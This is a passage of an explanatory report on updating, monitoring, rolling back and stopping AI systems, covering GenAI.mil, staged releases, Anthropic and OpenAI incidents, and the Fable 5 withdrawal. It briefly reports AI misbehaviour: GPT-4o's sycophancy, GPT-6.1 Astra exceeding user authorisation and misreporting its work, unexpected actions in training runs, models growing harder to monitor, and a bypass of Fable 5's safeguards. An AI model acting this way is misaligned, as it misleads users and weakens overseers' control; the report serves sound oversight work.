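The memo also treats authorisations, testing and contracting as possible "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Security authorisation is based on federal law, so the board can probably shorten it but not abolish it. In the same memo, Hegseth told programme managers to buy systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This may save more time in the long run.

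### What happened on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Other models took much longer to arrive:

| Model | Agreement announced | Expected | Available | Wait after announcement |
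|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 22 December 2025 | January 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 252 days |
| ChatGPT | 9 February 2026 | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |

The Department of War promised Grok for early 2026 in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Hegseth then said in a speech on 12 January that it would go live that month (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). OpenAI gave no date for ChatGPT in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but in June a company official expected it to launch in early July.

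Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes some of the work behind these waits. Sensitive information cannot go into the commercial version of ChatGPT, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former defence official said the work included finding computing capacity, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and assembling the data the model would use. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

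The 30-day target covers new models from the date of their public release, so these waits don't strictly break it. GPT-5.6 is a better test. OpenAI planned to release it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil 53 days later with GPT-5.4, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work said GPT-5.6 would follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon therefore missed the target for this model by at least 23 days. Later versions may arrive faster because the separate environment now exists.

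### Access is not integration

A new model may not change much about how people work, even if it arrives on time. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no application programming interface (API), which would let other software send requests to the model. The official also could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox, and said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems.

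The complaint about agents is puzzling, because staff had already built more than 100,000 of them with Agent Designer. The official may not have known about the tool, or may have meant agents that can act in other government software. The number of agents is also a poor measure of their usefulness. Breaking Defense reports that staff had used them about 1.1 million times by mid-April, an average of only about 11 times per agent.

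If the logistics command's clerks had only a chatbot and needed two minutes to paste in each document and copy out the summary, the day's 400 documents would take them more than 13 hours. With an API, the document store could send each file to the model automatically.

A Pentagon task force worked with the Army's 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut one cybersecurity job from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team built it in a tent at the division's base, then recruited the officers involved to spread its use.

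Integrating a model with other software makes it more useful but harder to replace. A user who dislikes a chatbot's new answers can stop using it, but when the model inside the document store changes, someone has to check that its summaries still fit the form that other software expects. A department that measured its speed on GenAI.mil would therefore underestimate how long it takes to change a model that other systems depend on.

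### What each new model resets

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race. In his memo, he tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave quite as intended. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, similarly argued at an intelligence conference that a military that avoids these risks could be overtaken by its adversaries. A more ordinary reason for speed is that newer models usually make fewer mistakes, so a command that waits six months puts up with errors it could have avoided.

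But after each swap, some of what testers and users learned about the old model no longer applies. Suppose the logistics command's old model misses 10 of every 1,000 hazardous-goods warnings. The clerks have noticed that most of these are in footnotes, so they check the footnotes and catch eight. A new model misses only five, but most of those are in handwritten notes, and the clerks catch just one. Four warnings now get past both the model and the clerks, up from two.

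The clerks would eventually learn the new pattern, unless the model changed again first. With a new model every 13 weeks, the command would see only about 1,800 documents containing warnings between changes, however many years it used the tool.

The loss is only partial. The command can run its old test documents through the new model overnight, and most of what it knows about its document store and staff accounts still applies. A new model is harder to check on GenAI.mil, where a new version of Gemini could change the behaviour of thousands of agents on the same day. Many of the people who built those agents can't write code, and they probably have no test cases to run.

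Project AMMO also gives little support for the 30-day target. The Navy needs fast updates because the sea floor or the mines have changed, which is a good reason to expect the old model to do worse, whereas a supplier releasing a new model is no evidence that the old one has stopped working.

How much this matters depends on what people use the model for. Thirty days seems reasonable for drafting documents that someone will review, which is much of what GenAI.mil is for. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the platform's models in combat. But Hegseth's memo calls for rapid updates at every level of the military, including in systems whose mistakes may be hard to catch in time. For those systems, the Pentagon could treat 30 days as the deadline for getting a new model to its testers, and let each command keep the old one until the new one passes. The contract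 should then require the supplier to keep the old version available.

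## Releasing in stages and noticing faults

An organisation that keeps its old model available can release the new one in stages instead of moving everyone to it on the same day. This limits how many people a fault can affect, but it may not reveal the fault any sooner, because a small group of users makes few complaints.

### How a staged release works

Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas. Everyone else keeps the old version and serves as the control group. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, explains what a team has to decide before starting.

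The canary group should resemble real use, so a depot that never handles hazardous goods would be a poor choice for the logistics command. The team also chooses what to measure, such as the share of requests that fail and how long each request takes. Google recommends measures that reflect problems users would notice, and perhaps no more than a dozen of them.

The waiting period has to include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load. It also has to fit the release schedule. A team that releases a new version every day can't watch each one for a week unless it runs several trials at once, which Google strongly advises against because the trials can distort each other's results.

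The last decision is the rule for widening or stopping the release. For example, software could return the canary group to the old version if the new one fails twice as often as the old one does in the control group. A rule that is too strict stops good releases and staff may start to ignore it, while one that is too loose lets faults through.

Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If everyone gets it at once, its failures affect 20% of all requests, but if it handles only 5% of the traffic, they affect 1%. The team could overlook so few failures unless it measures the two versions separately. Comparing this week's results with last week's is a poor substitute for a control group. If the command switched every depot on a Monday and a large fuel shipment arrived the same day, it could mistake the effect of the shipment for a fault in the model.

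A short trial with a small group can catch only severe faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a canary stage as lasting from a few hours to a day, which is enough to notice a fivefold increase in crashes. Subtler faults may show up when the release widens to 10% or 50% of users. In an older account of its staged releases, Uber estimated that it needed about 18,000 users in total across the two groups being compared to be 90% confident that a typical measure had not worsened by more than 3%.

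One of Uber's statistical tests also raised false alarms in just over 30% of cases, because it treated several sessions by the same person as independent evidence. A test that allowed for this reduced the rate to 5%, even though Uber was checking the results continuously.

Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

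AI companies also use stages before a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving a model from a closed research environment to employees and then to customers, with a safety review before each move. In September 2026 the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done.

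### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new model receives the same inputs as the current system, but nobody acts on its outputs. Software records these outputs so the team can compare them with the current system's outputs or with what later happened. The logistics command can use this method in its first audit and again each time it considers a new model.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that by October 2025 the company was shadowing new models in more than 75% of its critical online uses, and planned to reach 100% by the end of the year. A model that passes its checks then gets a small share of real traffic. If errors, delays or processor use exceed a limit, software automatically restores the last good version. Uber says its continuous checks now reveal within hours problems that used to last for days, but it doesn't say how many.

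Shadow running protects users because they never see the new model's output, but when the old and new models' summaries differ, someone has to work out which is right. It also works badly for conversations, because a user's second question depends on the answer to the first, and the user has seen only the old model's answer. Agents that edit files or send messages are even harder to shadow, because the team has to block those actions and so cannot see their consequences. For these systems, a staged release to real users may be the only realistic trial.

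### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

Suppose an online service handles a million interactions a day, and a new version has a fault that affects one interaction in 2,000. Only 2% of the people who encounter the fault report it. If the new version handles 1% of the traffic:

reports per day = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/2,000 × 0.02 = 0.1

If the reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving at least one within *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.1t). This is about 10% within one day and 26% within three. To be 95% sure of a report, the team would have to wait 30 days. With a full release, it would expect ten reports a day.

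On average, 50 people encounter the fault before one reports it, whatever the size of the stage. That takes ten days at 1% of traffic and less than two and a half hours at full release. If the team relies on complaints, a small stage therefore does not reduce the average number of people affected before the first complaint, but it does limit how many more are affected while the team decides what to do. If that decision takes six hours, about one more person encounters the fault at 1% of traffic, compared with 125 at full release.

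An intermediate stage makes it much more likely that the team receives a report of a fault before full release. If the team goes from 1% to everyone after three days, there is a 74% chance that the full release begins without a single report. If it adds three days at 10%, it can expect 3.3 reports in total and has a 96% chance of receiving at least one. By then the fault has affected about 165 people, fewer than it would affect in eight hours of full release. Catching the fault this way assumes that someone recognises the report as a sign of a new fault, which is optimistic if it arrives among dozens of ordinary complaints.

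The team can also look for faults itself. Checking a random sample by hand is less useful than it sounds. Experts who read 200 interactions a day, the pace of the command's auditors, would find a faulty one every ten days on average, which is no better than waiting for complaints. A program that checks all 10,000 interactions in the 1% stage and catches 80% of the faulty ones would find four a day:

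| How the team looks for the fault | Expected finds per day | Chance of a find on day one | Within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reports, 1% stage | 0.1 | 10% | 26% |
| Experts reading 200 interactions, 1% stage | 0.1 | 10% | 26% |
| Program checking every interaction, 1% stage | 4 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Users' reports, full release | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As in an audit, the program would raise some false alarms for the experts to dismiss, and it could miss faults it wasn't instructed to look for. Monitoring the most advanced models may also become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch unwanted behaviour are weakening.

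Small organisations handle too few cases for this kind of detection. The logistics command handles 400 documents a day across six depots, so a fault in one document in 2,000 would appear at any one depot about once a month. Releasing a new model to one depot for a week could show that it fails on a common form, but would probably miss the rarer fault. The command could learn more by running thousands of archived documents through the model, or by asking its supplier what larger customers have found.

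### Faults with delayed outcomes

The calculation assumes that users can see the fault as soon as it happens. Suppose the command also used AI to forecast how many truck engines it would need in 90 days, and an update made the forecasts too low. If the command tried the update at one depot for three days and then extended it to the other five, it would rely on bad forecasts at all six depots for 87 days before it could check the first one against actual demand. Even if it stopped using the model on day 90, it would already have ordered too few engines for the following weeks.

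A missed diagnosis can stay hidden for even longer. A patient who goes home after a reassuring result has no reason to complain, so users may report almost none of these faults. If the patient returns months later, doctors may treat the illness without checking the software's original result.

The team can shorten the wait by using cases whose outcomes it already knows. Uber requires teams to test new models against historical data before release, and it monitors whether the pattern of predictions changes afterwards. If the command's engine forecasts fell by a fifth on the day of an update, the command could investigate before finding out which forecasts were right. GSA officials told GAO that they repeatedly run leading chatbot models through the same tests. This can reveal that a model has become worse at the tasks tested, but not at other tasks.

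### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail when they began and why the company took so long to find them. The following spring, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, which it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

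| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September | 30; up to 44 |
| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A software bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 |
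| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write less reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model. Users began complaining in early August, but these complaints looked like normal variation. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests, 20 times the original share. A canary trial of the original change could not have shown this increase, because the traffic change came more than three weeks later.

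Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, perhaps three weeks into the 30 days before the first fix. Nobody was systematically looking for a cause until then, so detection took most of that time. The fix then took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem resolved on 17 September, a day before the date the company gives for completing the fix on Amazon's cloud service.

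Anthropic had been using benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, but none caught the faults in time. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final answer may still be right. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points on a fresh set of 1,000 questions. A fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points, which is too little to stand out.

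Users also described different symptoms. Some saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Requests from the same user tended to return to the same server, so a few people had repeated trouble and most had none. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

The word-choice fault was particularly hard to find. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem that happened to hide a deeper bug in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the original problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

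Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations, added a check for unexpected characters and said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve customers. Testing on those systems should help most with routing faults, which may never occur on a separate test system.

The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and related products but not the underlying service, so they are not evidence that these measures failed. In the change of 4 March, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly weaker answers in return for speed, because users had complained of long waits. It reversed the change when users said they preferred better answers.

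The lost reasoning came from a more conventional bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment and a separate display change had made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Employees are a convenient first group for a staged release, but a poor one if they use a different version from customers.

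The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers investigating the other complaints ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic found this fault in four days, probably because it was already looking for faults. It has since promised broader tests, waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable, and wants more employees to use the public version.

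### The Epic sepsis predictor

Hospitals used a prediction model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for about three years before researchers published an independent check of it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released the model in 2018. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

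In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A perfect model would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations.

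Much of the difference came from how Epic had defined success. It had identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by flagging cases that doctors already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after staff had begun to act. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

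Staff had no easy way to notice the problem themselves. Doctors can be certain that a patient had sepsis only afterwards, and staff see no alert whether the model has missed a case or the patient is healthy. The model's results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside evaluations, so good results at one hospital would have been weak evidence that the model worked at another.

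Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so most alerts were still false, although the share was roughly twice the original's.

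For the comparison, the hospitals used a form of shadow running in which they kept calculating the old version's scores in the background after the new version began sending alerts. Having only the new version send alerts may have favoured it slightly, because its alerts could prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. However, the researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level, which makes a large distortion less likely.

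In August 2025, four years after the published warning from Michigan, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, compared with 95 on the new one. The new version had been available for more than three years before its first multicentre validation appeared. Yet one six-hospital health system in that study recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, enough to estimate the model's score to within about 0.01. A large health system could therefore check such a model in a few months, if someone there has the job of doing it.

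## Stopping a system or returning to an earlier version

An organisation can often stop a faulty AI system before anyone understands the fault. If the logistics command's tool starts leaving out hazardous-goods warnings, an administrator can block it in a minute and engineers can find the cause afterwards. But blocking the tool also stops the good summaries, so the command may prefer a slower measure that keeps more of the tool working.

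### The options, from fastest to slowest

The order below is approximate, because a well-prepared team can restore an old version faster than an unprepared team can find the right switch.

| Measure | What must exist beforehand | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deny further requests | A checkpoint that every request has to pass | Anything the system has already produced or done |
| Switch off one feature | A switch for it, and software that works without it | Results the feature has already passed to other software |
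| Change the model's instructions | A way to edit the system prompt quickly, and tests for the new wording | Habits from training, which new wording can only dampen |
| Send requests to another model | A second model that is connected, approved and tested, with enough servers | Decisions people based on the first model's answers |
| Restore the previous version | A saved copy that still works with today's data and software | Actions the faulty version has already taken |
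| Repair the data and actions left behind | A record of what the system produced and where it went | Harm that is already final, such as a sale at a loss |

OpenAI built a checkpoint of this kind, called Control Room, for its research computers. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identity number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before generating anything. After a stop order, Control Room blocks further generation for that job. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI put the check outside the jobs' code because researchers keep changing that code.

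According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, all model output stops if Control Room itself fails. This is a reasonable choice for research, where a needless halt mostly wastes time, but a hospital might not want to lose every sepsis alert because a permissions server crashed.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In the serious incidents studied closely, engineers used a rollback, the best-known remedy, in only 15.2% of cases. They added or disabled a feature in 7.6%, moved traffic to healthy servers in 2.7%, and improvised in 22.4%, for example by blocking one abusive user. Rollback helps only if a recent change caused the fault, so it can't fix worn-out hardware or a surge in demand. Engineers rarely started by repairing the code, because writing and releasing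 new code takes longer than working around the problem. Bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes.

An earlier version of a system can have the same fault as the version it replaces. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for a machine-learning model that detects bots brought down much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites. Engineers moved two services to an older version of the traffic software. Cloudflare (2025) explains that this version had a milder form of the same problem. It kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people.

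Cloudflare's timeline also shows that diagnosis can take up much of an outage. An automated test found the problem three minutes after it began. Engineers then took two hours and six minutes to become confident which file was causing it, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. They needed another 53 minutes to restore an old copy of the file. Some services took a further two hours and 36 minutes to recover, in part because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard.

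### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

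| Part of the exposure time | What happened | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, then monitored it for two days. The problem was clear by Sunday. | 3 days |
| Decision | OpenAI chose to act on Sunday. | Hours |
| Execution, first step | Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. | Hours |
| Execution, second step | Staff began a full rollback on Monday. | 24 hours |

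The exposure lasted about five days, from when the first users received the update to the end of the rollback. Detecting the problem took most of that time. OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The new instructions reduced the harm in the meantime, but they could not remove what the model had learned, so OpenAI still needed to restore the older version.

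OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results of its offline tests, which use stored questions, generally looked good. But none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and a model that flatters ordinary people would easily pass them.

The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged their response by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. But OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The company was therefore testing the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault. Testing it on more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

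Testing each change separately didn't reveal the problem either. The update combined several changes, including the new use of ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from tests and users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

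OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' doubts is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers presumably have vague doubts about good updates too, and a company that acted on every one would release very little. But the existing model was working, so OpenAI could have waited a few days while the testers looked for a way to measure the problem they suspected. For example, they could have given the old and new models the same bad business plan and compared how often each one praised it.

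OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let testers' judgements block a launch even when user trials look good, and planned an extra trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. These steps could catch a similar fault earlier, but neither they nor the return to the old model can help people who acted on bad advice during those five days.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

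Two failures of conventional software show more clearly why reversing a change may not repair its effects. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software sent orders to stock exchanges through eight servers. The firm installed new software on the servers in stages from 27 July 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

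The missed server still held an old trading program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a marker that had once switched this program on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and started the old program. The program was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the share counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting the program. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

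Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the marker and now started the old program on those servers too. The earlier version had been safe a week before, but the orders had changed since. A team that relies on a rollback therefore needs to test the earlier version with current inputs.

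When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Changing the software could not cancel those trades. The firm lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices, since the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

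CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' Windows computers and regularly downloads small files that describe new methods of attack. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that connected after the withdrawal were safe, but those that had already loaded the file crashed.

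Some of these computers then crashed every time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike could correct the file for everyone at once, but customers had to recover these machines themselves. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor 2024 07 19* (2024) gave them a workaround for machines that could not stay online. Television stations went off the air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was disrupted, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

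CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the withdrawal, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the number online with the week before and include installations that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines customers had repaired. Because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, the 99% figure suggests that recovery was almost complete after 11 days.

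The faulty file had passed an automatic check because the checker had a bug. CrowdStrike trusted the check partly because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main security software, but not on these files. CrowdStrike has since promised to release the files in stages, test rolling them back and give customers more control over when they arrive.

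AI systems can leave both kinds of damage. An agent that places orders or sends messages creates commitments to other people, as Knight's software did, while a model on disconnected tablets may have to be repaired on each tablet separately. Suppose the logistics command's tool had also copied its truncated summaries into the depots' stock records for 78 hours. If correcting each of the 1,300 records took five minutes, one clerk would need about 108 hours, or nearly 14 working days, after a one-minute stop. If the command had not logged which records the tool changed, the clerk would first have to search all the depots' stock records to find them.

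### Who may order a stop

A faster way to stop a system helps little if nobody is sure whether to use it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged a research run within minutes in September 2026, but according to NDTV, staff stopped it only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since reported a limit of 35 seconds from stop order to halt, though CIOL points out that this period begins only after someone or something has decided to intervene. OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

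Knight's employees had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC concluded that they needed it. It also announced a $12 million settlement over the firm's inadequate safeguards (SEC, 2013). Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program. Nobody acted on these warnings because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

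Making stopping the default can shorten the decision, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, and if they cannot agree, the result should be a pause. Alerting several teams makes a response more likely, but each team may wait for another to act. Naming one person on duty who can order a stop without anyone else's approval would reduce that risk.

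Software can also stop a system automatically. Knight had automatic cut-offs for some of its other trading, but not for the system that failed. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The faulty trades built up about $6.65 billion in positions over 45 minutes, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal trading, since the account held positions from several sources, but at the same rate the faulty trades would have passed even a $200 million limit in less than a minute and a half.

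Automatic stops work best when a fault causes damage quickly and is easy to measure. They would have done little to catch the fault in GPT-4o, whose user ratings looked good. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. People's reports were also more likely than automated alerts to go to the wrong team first. A clerk who notices a bad summary therefore needs a simple way to reach someone who can act on it.

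### False alarms and delay

Stopping a system at every alert can interrupt service unnecessarily. Of the incidents that monitors reported in Microsoft's generative AI services, 11% were false alarms, nearly three times the share in its other services. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 19.7% ended without intervention, for example because the software retried a failed request. An automatic stop could have turned some of these brief faults into longer outages.

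The choice depends on the probability *p* that an alert is real. It makes sense to stop before investigating if

p × harm while waiting > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

Suppose the logistics command receives an alert that the tool may be omitting hazardous-goods warnings, and one such alert in ten is real. The investigation will take six hours, during which about 100 documents will arrive, five of them with warnings. The clerks can read 25 of the 100 by hand, so stopping the tool would delay the other 75. Waiting risks an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 missed warnings, while stopping causes an average of 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 needless delays. The command should therefore stop the tool if it considers one missed warning worse than 135 late documents. For explosives or toxic chemicals it probably would, even though most such alerts are false.

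A partial stop may avoid most of this trade-off. If the shipping forms identify dangerous cargo, the command can send those documents to the clerks and keep the tool running for everything else. The clerks would then read about five extra documents in six hours, well within their capacity, and a false alarm would do little harm. But engineers have to build and test this way of rerouting documents before the alert arrives.

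The harm a mistake could do can also guide who gets the authority to stop the tool. The command could let any supervisor pause it at one depot, and have a duty officer decide whether to stop it at all six. Someone should have to confirm that the fault is gone before the tool restarts, because pressure to restore it will grow as unread documents accumulate. An outside authority may also force a stop, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026, so the duty officer needs a fallback that works at any time.

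## Taking a product off the market or a fleet off the road

A duty officer at the logistics command can pause the command's tool and decide when to restart it. If the supplier or a government withdraws the model the tool runs on, the command can't decide when the tool stops or restarts. A government needs a legal power to withdraw a model, and most such powers cover particular products, such as cars or medical devices. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear public process for restricting access to a private company's AI model. When officials wanted two models off the market in June 2026, they used export law.

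### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch, researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic what it had found, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

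On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic then needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those living in the United States and those it employed. US rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

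Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

### What the 90 minutes measured

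According to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. More detailed accounts show that the 90 minutes began with a phone call, hours before the written order arrived. Axios puts the call at 1pm, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) puts it at 1:15pm. Officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, and Anthropic spent the 90 minutes trying to find out what worried them.

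The end of access can also be dated fairly closely. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the notice on Anthropic's status page, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice from Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 or 1:15pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes |
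| 2:30 or 2:45pm | The 90 minutes run out, with both models still running |
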